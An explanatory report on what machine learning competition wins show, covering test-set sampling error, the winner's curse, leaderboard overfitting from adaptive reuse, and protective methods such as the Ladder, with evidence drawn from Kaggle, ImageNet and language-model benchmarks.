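# What machine learning competition wins reveal about general capability and what they hide

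## How a machine learning competition works and what a win can show

In a machine learning competition, many entrants build models for the same task, and an organiser ranks the models by one fixed rule on data the entrants have not seen. A model here is a program that has learned from examples, such as one that names the main object in a photograph after training on a million correctly labelled photographs. The examples used for learning are the training data, and the data the organiser holds back for scoring are the test set. Hardt (2025), in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, calls this split the "one simple trick" on which machine learning depends. Entrants may use the training data however they like, but they are ranked by their models' scores on the test set. A benchmark uses the same split but has no closing date, so researchers can compare models on it over months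 or years.

The winner of a machine learning competition is the entrant with the best score on one test set. People often infer more from a win, for instance that the model is good at the task in everyday use, or that its builders have come closer to a machine with broad abilities. Whether they are right depends first on how the score comes about.

### One contest from start to finish

Kaggle is a website that has hosted open machine learning competitions since 2010, including one on predicting the quality of photographs. The organiser of a contest typically publishes a training set, in which every example comes with the right answer (its label), and a test set without the labels. Entrants train their models on the training set, use them to predict the labels of the test set and upload the predictions. Kaggle then scores the predictions by comparing them with the hidden labels.

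Entrants see only part of that score while the contest runs. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) reports that the test set in the photograph contest held 12,000 items. Kaggle used 3,600 of them for the public leaderboard, the ranking shown during the contest, and kept the other 8,400 for the private leaderboard, which decides the winner. Entrants made 1,830 submissions.

Contests use two leaderboards because entrants learn from the public one. They upload a set of predictions, look at the score, keep the change that raised it and try another. Using earlier scores on the same test set to choose the next entry is called adaptive reuse. After enough rounds, a model can fit the quirks of those 3,600 items, so its public score rises without any gain on other photographs. Most contests therefore cap daily or total submissions, according to *How to Host a Data Competition* (2019). The private leaderboard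 is the stronger safeguard because Kaggle computes a private score for every submission but shows none of them until the contest closes. According to a Packt handbook for entrants, each entrant picks a few submissions, usually two, for the final ranking before the contest closes, and Kaggle's staff check that the leaders followed the rules before the ranking becomes official.

The public and private rankings can differ greatly. In M5 Forecasting, a contest on predicting Walmart's daily sales over 28 days, many leading teams multiplied their forecasts by a factor between 1.02 and 1.05, because June sales had risen in earlier years and doing so improved their public scores. Sales did not rise in June 2016. Bönisch and Losaria (2025) report in *Kaggle Chronicles* that some of the public top hundred fell sharply, while teams that had not used the multiplier climbed by 1,000 to 5,000 places. M5's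 private leaderboard covered a later period than its public one, so the fall reflects both tuning to the public scores and a change in sales patterns. When an organiser splits a single pool of data at random, such a change cannot explain a gap between the rankings.

### What a score measures

A model that correctly names 9,000 of the 10,000 images in a test set has an accuracy of 90%. On another 10,000 images from the same source, it would score slightly higher or lower because the mix of easy and hard images would differ. The standard error gives the typical size of this sampling error. It equals √(p(1 − p)/n) for an accuracy p on n images. In this example it is √(0.9 × 0.1/10,000) = 0.003, or 0.3 percentage points. The score would fall within two standard errors of the model's true accuracy in about 95 of 100 such samples, so a measured 90% is consistent with a true accuracy of roughly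 89.4% to 90.6%.

The standard error of a score shrinks only with the square root of the number of test items, so small tests are very noisy. A score of 90% on 100 items has a standard error of 3 percentage points. ARC Prize, a contest in which programs solve puzzles made of coloured grids, had a private test set of 100 items, and by 2024 its organisers had reported about 10,000 scores on it, according to *Revisiting the Task of Building Damage Assessment by Satellite Imaging* (2026).

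A ranking is somewhat more reliable than the scores behind it, because all entrants are tested on the same images. Suppose a rival gets 90.3%. If the two models made their mistakes independently, the standard error of the gap between them would be 0.42 points. In practice, models tend to get the same hard images wrong. If exactly one of the two is right on only 4% of the test set, the standard error falls to 0.2 points. A lead of 0.3 points is then 1.5 standard errors, which chance could easily produce.

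Blum and Hardt looked for this kind of luck in the photograph contest. The 50 best submissions did slightly worse on the public items than on the private ones, the opposite of what fitting to the public leaderboard would produce. To check whether the gap was meaningful, they randomly split the private set in half and rescored the submissions on each half. The original gap was no larger than they would expect from chance.

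The formula accounts only for chance in which test items were drawn. In *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025) distinguish the *empirical error*, a model's average error on the test items, from the *expected error*, its average error over the whole population the items came from. They argue that the first can be used to estimate the second only if the test set is large enough, its items are drawn independently from the same population, and the model is independent of the test data. Adaptive reuse of the test set violates the last condition, and the standard error does not show when this has happened.

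### Contests with and without people

ImageNet, an annual image-recognition contest that began in 2010, compares models with each other, as do Kaggle and ARC Prize. Each answer takes a model little compute, so a test set can have as many as 100,000 items.

In another group of contests, AI systems work on problems written for human contestants. Examples are the programming contests of the Japanese site AtCoder, where AI systems competed with human programmers in 2026, and the international olympiads in informatics and mathematics for school students. These contests have only a few, hard problems. The mathematical olympiad has six, so each is worth a sixth of the total, and the sampling error of a score is much larger than on ImageNet. But the problems are new, competitors have had no public leaderboard to tune their systems against, and outsiders can easily interpret a system's score by comparing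 it with the human results.

That scale is harder to interpret for a program than for a student. Teachers and employers can infer a good deal from a student's gold medal because they know what earlier medallists went on to do. For programs, that record has to be built from scratch. The conditions may also differ, since a person works alone for a few hours, while a team with an AI system may run it on many machines and choose among its attempts.

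### Why wins came to carry weight

Shared tests grew out of distrust of laboratories' self-reported results. In the early 1960s, several American laboratories had programs for reading handwritten characters, and each tested its program on its own samples. Highleyman and Kamentsky, two researchers at Bell Labs, collected 1,800 characters from 50 writers and tried the published methods on them. One method was 19.6% accurate on these characters, though its inventors had reported 78.4%. *AI as a Sport* (Orr and Kang, 2024) recounts this history and adds that Bledsoe, one of those inventors, then trained his program on characters from 40 of the writers and tested it on characters from the other ten, probably the first documented split into training and test data.

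DARPA, the research agency of the US Defense Department, spent millions of dollars on AI in the 1960s with little to show for it. When it returned to the field in 1986, its manager Charles Wayne tied funding to what became the Common Task Framework: a precise task, shared data and a numerical score calculated by a separate government institute. Funders could then judge progress without relying on laboratories' own claims. Some researchers disliked the system, and one complained of being back in first grade. But according to Orr and Kang, laboratories were soon testing themselves every hour, and some joined the evaluations without DARPA funding.

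Netflix brought large cash prizes and mass participation to machine learning competitions. In 2006 it offered $1 million for a program that predicted its customers' film ratings 10% more accurately than its own program did. About 40,000 teams formed to compete. Netflix ranked entries on a public leaderboard and kept a second test set private.

The 2012 ImageNet contest ran from June to October, according to the timetable on the contest page of ImageNet (2012). In June the organisers released 1.2 million training photographs in 1,000 categories, along with 50,000 more for entrants to check their models on. In July they released 100,000 test photographs without labels. Entries closed on 30 September and the results came out in October, with no running leaderboard during the contest. A model could make five guesses per photograph, because a picture labelled "strawberry" may also show an apple,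 and it scored a hit if one of them matched the label.

The ImageNet (2012) results list an error rate of 16.4% for the winning team, SuperVision, using only the supplied training data, and 15.3% with extra data. The runner-up had 26.2%. SuperVision, a team of Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton from the University of Toronto, entered a deep convolutional neural network, a model of many layers that learns visual features from raw pixels. It had 60 million adjustable numbers and took about a week to train on two graphics processors. The runner-up and most other rivals used features that people had designed by hand.

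| Year | Winner | Error | Runner-up | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | NEC | 28.2% | Xerox | 33.6% |
| 2011 | Xerox | 25.8% | University of Amsterdam | 31.0% |
| 2012 | University of Toronto | 16.4% | University of Tokyo | 26.2% |
| 2013 | Clarifai | 11.7% | National University of Singapore | 13.0% |
| 2014 | Google | 6.7% | University of Oxford | 7.3% |

These figures, for entries trained on the supplied data only, come from Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues (2014), in *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge*. The 2012 results stand out because the rest of the field had stopped improving. Tokyo's second-place score was slightly worse than the winning score of the year before, although the organisers had changed some categories in between. Leads of five points had occurred before. Sampling error cannot account for Toronto's lead. Russakovsky and colleagues drew new samples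 from the test photographs at least 20,000 times, with repeats allowed, and rescored the entries on each. The resulting 99.9% intervals were 16.04% to 16.80% for SuperVision and 25.71% to 26.65% for the runner-up.

In 2013 the contest attracted 24 teams, compared with 21 in the previous three years combined, and the vast majority followed the 2012 winner in using deep convolutional networks. By 2015 the best reported error was 3.57%. Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026) credits the 2012 result with starting the deep learning revolution, after about 25 years of waning interest and funding. Contest results have since earned recognition outside computing. The protein-structure models behind a share of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry became known by beating all earlier methods at CASP, a contest that began in 1994.

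### Five claims that a win may support

"They won" can mean several claims, some much broader than others. Freiesleben and Zezulka express this as M(F) ∧ A → I, where the measured scores M of a set of models F support an inference I only together with assumptions A. Broader inferences need more assumptions. For the 2012 ImageNet winner, the claims would be as follows.

1. It was the best on this test sample. SuperVision made fewer errors than any rival on those 100,000 photographs. This needs correct scoring and entrants who kept to the rules.
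2. It would be the best on a new sample from the same source, such as another 100,000 photographs that the same organisers gather and label in the same way. The evidence here is a lead well beyond sampling error and a test set that has not shaped the models, or better still an actual new sample.
3. It would be the best on similar data: photographs from other collections, or sorted into other categories. Someone has to run the models on such data and see whether the order holds.
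4. It is good at the practical task. The organisers' stated purpose was to help people search for photographs and to label them automatically. A claim about that needs evidence that the categories and the scoring rule match what users want, and that the errors that remain are ones they can live with.
5. It is generally capable, meaning competent across many tasks, including ones for which nobody prepared it. This takes results from many different tasks, and a reason to think that they reflect a common ability.

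Evidence for one of these claims is not enough to establish the next. A scoring rule can be fair to all entrants and still fit the practical task poorly. Freiesleben and Zezulka give an example from ImageNet's five-guess rule. For a photograph of a miniature schnauzer, the answer "miniature schnauzer, tiger, pirate, shovel, fan" counts as correct, while a list with two other kinds of schnauzer and an Irish terrier counts as an error.

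A win shows that a model did better than the other entries, which may all have done the task badly. In the Fragile Families Challenge, where researchers tried to predict events in young people's lives, even the best model predicted poorly. A Kaggle contest on brain tumours, which had scans from only about 310 cases, still produced a final ranking, although Bönisch and Losaria found its scores nearly indistinguishable from those of random guesses.

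Finally, a claim about a trained model needs a different test from a claim about the method that produced it. The Toronto network could only choose among 1,000 categories, but other teams copied the way it was built and trained. To find out how widely that method works, researchers have to train new models with it on other data, rather than test the original network on new photographs.

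## How picking the best of many entries inflates the winning score

The standard error describes how much luck affects the score of one model chosen before anyone sees the scores. A contest winner is chosen afterwards, for having the highest score. The highest of many noisy scores is usually partly due to luck, so it tends to exceed the winner's true level. This effect, called the winner's curse, appears even if no entrant learns anything from the leaderboard. When entrants do learn from it, the inflation can become far larger.

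### The luck in the best of 1,000 scores

Suppose 1,000 entries each have a true accuracy of 90%, and an organiser scores them all on 10,000 items. The standard error of each score is 0.3 percentage points. If the entries make their mistakes independently, their scores form a bell curve around 90%, and the highest of the 1,000 lies on average 3.24 standard errors above the middle. The top score will therefore be about 90 + 3.24 × 0.3 = 90.97%, with an expected lead over the runner-up of about nine items out of 10,000. On a new sample from the same source, the leader would average 90%, like every other entry.

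More entries raise the winning score, but slowly. Going from 10 entries to 10,000 adds only 0.7 points if errors are independent, and half that if they are strongly correlated:

| Equally good entries | Best score, in standard errors above the true level | Leader's expected score, independent errors | Leader's expected score, error correlation 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54 | 90.5% | 90.2% |
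| 100 | 2.51 | 90.8% | 90.4% |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 91.0% | 90.5% |
| 10,000 | 3.85 | 91.2% | 90.6% |

A small test inflates the winning score more than a large field does. With 1,000 independent entries and only 100 items, the leader would score about 98%. Even entries with no skill can look good. If 1,000 people answer 100 yes-or-no questions by flipping coins, the best of them will get about 66 right. *Inventing a coin-flip classifier* (2023) traces such results to confusing the best score in a group of models with the true performance of the best model. According to the paper, nobody knows which team in a public contest is the best, "only which was good combined with luck".

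The last column of the table is closer to real contests, where entries tend to fail on the same items. Part of the luck in a score is then shared by all entries, for example because the test sample happens to be easy, and this part doesn't affect who wins. The rest is specific to each entry. If the errors of any two entries have correlation ρ, this second part has a standard deviation of √(1 − ρ) standard errors. A correlation of 0.75 gives √0.25 = 0.5, which halves the leader's inflation from 0.97 to 0.49 points. For two models with 90% accuracy, that correlation means that exactly one of them is right on 4.5% of the items, compared with 18% if their errors were independent. The shared luck remains, so all the scores may still be a quarter of a point too high or too low.

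In Kaggle's photograph contest, the scores of the top 50 submissions mostly rose or fell together across Blum and Hardt's random splits of the private items. *The Ladder* attributes this to related models that failed on roughly the same photographs. Blum and Hardt also used the private data to compare the top submission on the public leaderboard with each of the next nine. After they corrected for making nine comparisons, only the eighth and ninth submissions differed significantly from the first, so the other seven may have been just as good.

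Entries also differ in true accuracy, and the more they differ, the less luck contributes to the winning score. Suppose true accuracies follow a bell curve with standard deviation τ, and each score has standard error σ. On average, a fraction τ²/(τ² + σ²) of the leader's advantage over the average entry then comes from higher true accuracy. If τ is 1 point and σ is 0.3, that fraction is 92%, and the best of 1,000 scores overstates the winner's accuracy by only about 0.28 points. If the entries are closer together, with τ also 0.3, half of the advantage is luck.

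The best entry can also lose because of luck. Suppose 999 entries have a true accuracy of 90% and one has 90.3%, again with independent errors and 10,000 items. The better entry will win about one contest in 60. Even if it were a full percentage point better than the rest, it would win only about half the time.

A private leaderboard guards against tuning to the public scores, but the winning score is still inflated because the organiser picks the highest of the finalists' noisy scores on the private items. To measure how good the winner really is, the organiser would have to score only the winner again, on a third sample.

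### Why adaptive reuse breaks the usual guarantee

If entrants fix their entries in advance, an organiser can bound the effect of this luck on the scores. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in probability theory, the chance that one model's score on n items differs from its true accuracy by more than ε is at most 2e^(−2ε²n). For k models, the chance that at least one score is off by that much is at most the sum of the separate chances, and so at most 2ke^(−2ε²n). Setting this limit to 5% and solving for ε gives an error of order √(log k / n). With 10,000 items, the error is 2.3 percentage points for 1,000 entries and only 3.0 for a million, so organisers can score very large fields on one test set.

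Hoeffding's inequality assumes that the choice of model does not depend on the test items, and adaptive reuse violates that assumption. The error bound must then cover every entry that people *might* have submitted, one for each possible series of earlier scores, not just the entries they did submit. A score on n items can take n + 1 values, so k scores allow up to (n + 1)^k different next entries. Using that number in place of k raises the bound to order √(k log n / n), which grows with the square root of k rather than of log k. For 400 scores on 4,000 items, the bound exceeds 50 points, which is too loose to be useful.

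Blum and Hardt showed that an upper bound of this kind, which could have been far too pessimistic, is roughly right for yes-or-no tasks. They did so by constructing an attack that works without a model, training data or access to the test items.

### Climbing a leaderboard with random labels

The attack works on any contest in which entrants upload yes-or-no labels and see a public score. One example is a contest with 4,000 public items and 400 submissions.

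1. The attacker submits 400 lists of random labels. Each scores close to 50%, with a standard error of 0.79 points, so some get 50.8% and others 49.2%.
2. The attacker flips every label in each list that scored below half. A list that was right on 49.2% of the public items becomes one that is right on 50.8%. After the flipping, the average list is right on about 50.6%.
3. For each item, the attacker takes the label that the majority of the 400 lists give, and submits the result.

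On a typical public item, about 202.5 of the 400 lists now have the right label, which is 2.5 more than an even split. The number of right votes varies from item to item with a standard deviation of 10, so the average lead is a quarter of a standard deviation. That is enough for the right label to win the vote on about 60% of the items, so the final submission scores about 60% on the public leaderboard. It scores 50% on fresh data, because the public scores contained no information about any other item.

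The version in *The Ladder* discards the lists that score below half instead of flipping them, as the version above does. That leaves about 200 lists to vote with, and the result scores roughly 57%. In both versions the gain grows in proportion to √(k/n) while it is small, so four times as many submissions almost double it. With 1,600 lists, the flipping version reaches 69%. Blum and Hardt simulated the attack with 12,000 labels, a third of them public, and the public score climbed while the score on the other 8,000 stayed near 50%. The attacker does not need to know which items are public.

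Only the last of the 401 submissions depends on earlier scores. Without it, the attacker would have the best of 400 random lists, which scores about 52.3%, an inflation of 2.3 points from the winner's curse alone. The last submission raises the inflation to 10 points.

Rounding the scores does little to prevent the attack, which works as long as the rounding error is below about 1/√n, or 0.016 for 4,000 items. Kaggle rounded to five decimal places at the time, so its rounding error was well below that limit. A cap on submissions is more effective because it limits k directly.

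A task with many possible labels is also harder to attack, because a random label is seldom right and each score therefore reveals less. Feldman, Frostig and Hardt (2019), in *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse*, proved that an attack using k scores on n test examples with m classes can gain no more than about √(k/(mn)) or k/n, whichever is larger, ignoring logarithmic factors. For 1,000 scores on ImageNet's 100,000 test photographs, which fall into 1,000 categories, the formula gives about 1 point, compared with 10 points for a yes-or-no task of the same size. Constants could shift both figures.

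### Leaderboards that give away less

Blum and Hardt's remedy is an algorithm called the Ladder, which updates an entrant's score only when a submission beats their lowest error rate so far by more than a margin η. The organiser fixes this margin at, say, one percentage point. When a submission clears it, the leaderboard shows the new error rate, rounded to a multiple of η. Otherwise it shows the old record again, and the entrant learns only that the submission was no clear improvement.

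The attack fails because the attacker now learns nothing from most random lists. Among 400 random lists, only six or seven on average score higher than all the lists before them, even with no minimum margin required, and the attacker can use only those few in the vote. Blum and Hardt simulated a stronger attack that counted only the record-breaking lists in the vote, and the Ladder's reported score still stayed within the range that the best of that many random lists would reach by luck. The Ladder removes the extra inflation from adaptive reuse but not the ordinary winner's curse.

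The proof counts possible leaderboard histories. An error rate between 0 and 1 can fall by η at most 1/η times, so the times and values of at most 1/η improvements fully describe what the leaderboard showed. The number of such histories is roughly (k/η)^(1/η). Its logarithm, about (1/η) log(k/η), replaces log k in the earlier formula, which gives a sampling error of about √(log(k/η)/(ηn)). The reported best score can also lag behind the true one by η. A smaller η reduces this lag but allows more histories. The two errors balance when η is about (log(kn)/n)^(1/3), which is also the order of the Ladder's total error. This error depends on the number of submissions only through a logarithm, however the entrant chooses them.

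The guarantee is useful only when there are many submissions. With the unknown constant set to 1, the bound for 4,000 test items and 400 submissions is 15 points, more than the attack gains on an ordinary leaderboard. With 4,000 submissions, the attack gains about 29 points, while the bound rises to 16. Halving the bound takes eight times as many test items, compared with four times for entries fixed in advance. *Climbing a shaky ladder* (Hardt, 2017) improved the rate from n^(−1/3) to n^(−0.4), where n is the number of test items, by adding randomness. Halving the bound then takes just under six times as many items. No leaderboard can do better than √(log k / n), where k is the number of submissions, because that much error remains even without adaptive reuse.

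Choosing a margin in advance is awkward, so Blum and Hardt also built a version of the Ladder that computes one from the data. It accepts a new record if the improvement exceeds one standard error of the difference between the new submission and the previous best. They reran the photograph contest with this version, using all 1,785 submissions that had been processed without errors. In the top ten, two entries on the private leaderboard swapped places and three on the public one changed order. The original contest had shown little overfitting, so this result mainly shows that the Ladder does no harm when a leaderboard is already reliable.

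An entrant with several accounts can get around the Ladder if the Ladder keeps a separate record for each account. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) calculates that the number of test items needed for a given accuracy grows in proportion to the number of accounts. Contests usually forbid multiple accounts. An organiser who does not trust entrants to follow the rule can keep one record for each rank on the leaderboard instead of one for each team.

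The reusable holdout is related to the Ladder but more general ("holdout" is another word for a test set). *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) describes a program called Thresholdout that sits between the analyst and the test set. When the analyst asks about a model, the program compares its average result on the training data with that on the test data. If the two are close, it returns the training figure, so the analyst learns only that they agree. If they differ, it returns the test figure with some random noise and deducts one unit from a fixed budget. The noise limits how much any single test item can influence the answers, a property known as differential privacy. In one experiment the labels were random, so no model's true accuracy could exceed 50%. When an analyst used the test set both to select 500 variables and to check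 the resulting model, the reported accuracy was over 63%, while Thresholdout gave figures at most about 4 points off. Hardt (2015), in *The reusable holdout*, explains that the budget can grow roughly with the square of the number of test items. He adds that the Ladder is more accurate for leaderboards, which need only the best score so far.

### Many criteria mean many records

The Ladder's protection depends on new records being rare, which they are when entries are ranked on a single scale. But language models now compete on many tasks at once, and users disagree about which tasks matter. *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (Allouah and Duchi, 2026) examines a leaderboard on which each user may weight the criteria differently and ask for the best model under those weights.

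Allouah and Duchi give an example with two criteria and three models, whose error rates are (0.1, 0.9), (0.4, 0.4) and (0.9, 0.1). With equal weights, the average errors are 0.5, 0.4 and 0.5, so the second model beats the first and the third is no improvement. But for a user who cares only about the second criterion, the third model is the best by far. Each model is a record under some weighting, so a leaderboard that serves all users has to reveal something about each. Allouah and Duchi define frontier capacity as the largest number of models that can become best in turn, each by a fixed margin. It grows exponentially with the number of criteria, so about log k criteria are enough to make every one of k submissions a record for some user, in which case the Ladder hides very little.

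The cost is easiest to see in the number of test items that a leaderboard needs to stay accurate to within a fixed error as the number of submissions k grows:

| What the leaderboard reports | How submissions are chosen | Test items needed grow like |
|---|---|---|
| Every score | In advance | log k |
| Every score | In response to earlier scores | k |
| Every score, with well-chosen noise | In response to earlier scores | √k |
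| Records on one scale (the Ladder) | In response to earlier scores | log k |
| Records under any weighting of a few criteria | In response to earlier scores | log k |
| Records under any weighting of about log k criteria or more | In response to earlier scores | √k |

A hundredfold increase in submissions, from 400 to 40,000, raises log k by a factor of 1.8 and √k by a factor of 10. The last line of the table describes the best that any method can do, and it is no better than giving a noisy answer about every submission. Hiding the scores and naming only the winner does not help either, because an attacker can enter a second model with a known score, see which wins, and narrow down the hidden score by repeating the comparison. Restricting the weightings does help. If users may compare models on only one criterion at a time, the √k dependence returns only when the number of criteria is of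 order k.

Allouah and Duchi offer an extension for a small number of criteria, called the Frontier Ladder. It keeps a submission's results only if they beat the record by a margin under at least one permitted weighting of the criteria, and it adds noise to the results it keeps.

Allouah and Duchi also tried the majority-vote attack on archived results from four language-model benchmarks. They divided the test items into one part for choosing the models to use in the attack, one part reused for feedback, and one part held out. Their "submissions" were routers, programs that send each question to one of two existing language models. Thousands of routers chose between the two models at random, and a final router sent each question to the model that most of the high-scoring routers had chosen. The two models took the place of the yes and no labels in the earlier version of the attack.

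The attacker got one of two kinds of feedback. Single-score feedback revealed a router's average score only when it set a new record. Multi-task feedback revealed a router's results on all tasks, unless an earlier submission had done at least as well on every task and better on at least one. A run's score gap is the largest difference, at any point in the run, between the published best score and the best score on held-out items. The table shows the gap that one run in ten met or exceeded. A false winner is a final router that ranked first against the real models on the reused items but not on the held-out ones.

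| Benchmark | Criteria | Reused items | Score gap, multi-task feedback | Score gap, single score | False winners, multi-task feedback | False winners, single score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELM Capabilities | 5 | 1,064 | 6.4 points | 3.9 points | 93.2% | 56.0% |
| LiveBench | 6 | 204 | 10.5 points | 7.2 points | 88.4% | 76.0% |
| HELM Lite | 10 | 2,721 | 4.6 points | 2.0 points | 99.2% | 0.8% |
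| Open LLM | 6 | 1,278 | 11.9 points | 3.5 points | 100% | 61.2% |
| Average | | | 8.4 points | 4.1 points | 95.2% | 48.5% |

Each figure comes from 250 runs, with 2,048 submissions per run on LiveBench and 32,768 on the other benchmarks. The final router never ranked first on the held-out items. On HELM Capabilities, with multi-task feedback, its average rank among 68 real models was 1.3 on the reused items and 5.7 on the held-out ones.

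Part of each score gap is ordinary sampling error. On HELM Lite, random routers set a new record in fewer than one run in 100, so single-score feedback revealed almost nothing. The gap was still 2.0 points because the two parts of the test set differ by chance. LiveBench's gaps are large partly because it has only 204 reused items. A fairer measure of the harm from richer feedback is how much larger the gap is than under single-score feedback. This difference ranges from 2.5 points on HELM Capabilities to 8.5 on Open LLM.

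Requiring a new record to beat the old one by a minimum margin reduces the number of false winners. On HELM Capabilities, a margin of half a point cut the share of false winners from 93.2% to 66.8% with multi-task feedback, and from 56.0% to 8.4% with a single score. Larger margins cut it further but also start to hide real improvements.

### Whether ordinary developers behave like attackers

Language model developers don't submit 32,768 random routers, and Allouah and Duchi say their results leave open how often ordinary development runs into this problem. Studies of finished Kaggle contests have found little severe overfitting. The theory describes the worst case, in which an entrant uses the feedback to overfit as much as possible. There are several proposed explanations for why real entrants overfit much less.

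Blum and Hardt suggest that researchers act like the Ladder of their own accord, ignoring small changes in the score and building only on clear improvements. Someone who does this learns little about the test set, even if the leaderboard reports every score to five decimal places. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019) offers another explanation, based on how similar the models are. If 1,000 entries make nearly the same mistakes, luck affects their scores in nearly the same way, and in effect far fewer than 1,000 different models have been tested. The correlation that halves the winner's curse therefore also protects against adaptive reuse.

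*What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (Bertran, Roth and Wu, 2026) compared two kinds of feedback for AI agents that do machine learning research. The agents, built on Claude Opus, trained models for eight tasks, including image classification and language modelling, and repeatedly checked them on a validation set, the equivalent of a competition's public leaderboard. In one condition they saw full scores, and in the other they saw one bit per submission, showing whether it had beaten the record. The agents with one-bit feedback did as well or better, so they had not needed the finer detail that allows overfitting.

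Counting the possible histories in the same way also gives a usable guarantee for one-bit feedback. If 50 submissions include a seventh record, the first seven records could have occurred in about 14 million different patterns. Only the logarithm of that number affects the margin of error, so the seventh record's score on 5,000 items is still within 4.7 points of the truth with 95% confidence, compared with 2.4 points for the first submission.

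In another experiment, Bertran and colleagues had an agent's finished strategy summarised in at most 32 tokens (words or pieces of words). They gave the summary and the training data to a fresh agent that had never seen the validation set, and this agent largely matched the original result. A summary that short has little room for the quirks of particular test items. They then gave agents direct access to the validation data and told them to maximise the score by any means. At 38 of 102 checkpoints, the validation result was more than 10% better than the held-out result, and fresh agents could not reproduce those gains from short summaries.

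These agents worked towards one score per task, a case the Ladder already covers. A developer who watches ten task scores and keeps whichever model leads on the mixture customers care about that month gets much more feedback from the same test items. Allouah and Duchi argue that, to find out whether this does harm in practice, researchers would have to trace which comparisons guided later models and then check the gains on fresh samples.

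## How much repeated use of a test set has distorted results

Kaggle's records can be used to check for this distortion, because every submission has both a public score, which its team could tune to, and a private one, which it could not. If teams fit their models to the public items, public scores should be better than private ones. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, 2019) compared the two scores in 120 contests and found very little test-set overfitting. Two experiments in 2026 reached a similar result using other methods. Overfitting remains a concern for small test sets, especially the 100 private puzzles of ARC Prize.

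### Public and private scores in 120 Kaggle contests

Roelofs and colleagues studied popular classification contests, each with at least 1,000 submissions. They focused mainly on the 34 that ranked entries by accuracy, and measured overfitting by subtracting a submission's accuracy on the private test items from its accuracy on the public ones. For these contests, they could calculate how large a difference chance would produce. If the organiser has split the test items at random, sampling error can raise or lower this difference, while tuning to the public items tends to raise it.

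They first plotted private against public accuracy for every submission. In 33 of the 34 contests, the fitted line was close to the line where the two accuracies are equal, so gains on the public items came with similar gains on the private ones. The contest with the most submissions, on predicting voting outcomes, had 35,247 submissions and 249,344 public items. A majority-vote attack that pooled that many scores on a yes-or-no task of that size could inflate a score by about 12 points, but the actual submissions stayed close to the line of equal accuracy.

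The top 10% of submissions by public score are worth checking separately because their teams have usually tuned the most. In the voting contest, these submissions still showed almost no gap between public and private scores. In a contest on predicting purchases from the insurer Allstate, their public scores were too high by about one point, at accuracies around 55%. Chance is unlikely to explain that gap, since its standard error is only about 0.24 points with 59,657 public and 139,199 private items. In a speech-recognition contest, public scores were too low by a similar amount, but there were only 3,171 public items, few enough for chance to produce a one-point gap.

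Roelofs and colleagues also calculated, for each submission, how often a random split of the test items would produce a gap at least as large as the real one. Most contests had more improbably large gaps than chance would produce. These gaps were most common among the top 10% of submissions and least common among teams' first submissions, as tuning would predict. But the calculation is so sensitive that, with Allstate's 199,000 items, even a gap of half a point counts as significant. It also treats each submission as if it had its own random split, when all of them share one. A NeurIPS reviewer of *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (2019) summarized the result well, saying that the evidence that overfitting exists is strong but its extent is mild.

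Averaged over all submissions, the gap was within about two points of zero in 29 of the 34 contests, with as many negative values as positive ones. The other five had larger positive gaps, and all five had unusual test sets:

- a contest on detecting surfaces with a robot, whose organisers confirmed that they had not split the items in a purely random way
- a contest with about 4,000 brain recordings that came from only seven people
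- a contest with 90 public items
- a contest with 209 private items
- a contest with 100 private items

Sampling error alone can produce a large gap on 100 or 200 items. In the contests with 209 and 100 private items, the gap also shrank among the very best submissions. Roelofs and colleagues therefore did not count any of the five contests as overfitting through reuse, and they suggest 10,000 test items as a reasonable minimum.

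Another NeurIPS reviewer objected to setting such contests aside. The reviewer said that the contest with seven people put different people in the public and private sets because a model would meet new people in practice, and argued that a random split would have made the model look better than it was. The reviewer added that tuning does the most harm when the two sets are similar but not identical. The objection is fair against any claim that public scores can be trusted in general, but it does not show that tuning caused the gap, because an untuned model would also do worse on unfamiliar people.

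The result also applies less widely than its 120 contests suggest. Most contests cap submissions, so the small gaps arose largely with caps in place. This weakens the grounds Roelofs and colleagues have for questioning whether limits on reuse make machine learning more reliable. They also left out regression contests, where models predict quantities, and did not study changes in rank. When hundreds of entries are nearly tied, sampling error alone can reorder them, so a team can fall many places without having overfitted.

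### Tuning on the test set on purpose

Contest archives record what teams built when they could tune to public scores, so they can't show what the same teams would have built without those scores. Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026) made that comparison in an experiment in *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*. Hyperparameters are the settings a developer chooses before training, such as how far each training step changes the model. The textbook advice is to choose them on a validation set and keep the test set for the final score, but many developers tune on the same data they use to report results, often because the official test labels are secret.

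Fregonara and colleagues used five benchmarks and eight model designs for each. They repeated the following procedure 30 times for every design:

1. They drew a new random split of the data into training, validation and test sets.
2. They trained 30 models, each with randomly chosen hyperparameters.
3. They picked the model with the best validation score and the model with the best test score.
4. They compared the test scores of these two models.

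That makes 5 × 8 × 30 × 30 = 36,000 trained models. Both selection rules use the same 30 models, so the difference in step 4 comes only from selecting on the test set. The table shows the range of results across the eight designs. The noise column is the standard deviation of the validation-tuned model's test accuracy over the 30 repetitions.

| Benchmark | Task | Test items | Average gain from test tuning | Run-to-run noise | Repetitions with no gain | Changes in ranking |
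|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST-1D | Digits as one-dimensional signals | 736 | 0.72–1.56 points | 1.76–2.54 points | 41% | None |
| CIFAR-10 | Small photographs | 11,040 | 0.08–0.18 points | 0.21–0.29 points | 48% | None |
| RTE | Whether one text implies another | 509 | 1.26–2.81 points | 1.75–2.73 points | 26% | None |
| MRPC | Whether two sentences are paraphrases | 750 | 0.99–1.58 points | 1.21–1.41 points | 13% | One neighbouring pair |
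| CoLA | Whether a sentence is grammatical | 1,763 | 0.20–0.85 points | 0.76–0.97 points | 20% | One neighbouring pair |

The average gain was smaller than the run-to-run noise in 35 of the 40 combinations of design and benchmark. In the repetitions with no gain, both rules nearly always picked the same model. The two pairs that swapped places were too close to tell apart under either rule, and the top design never changed.

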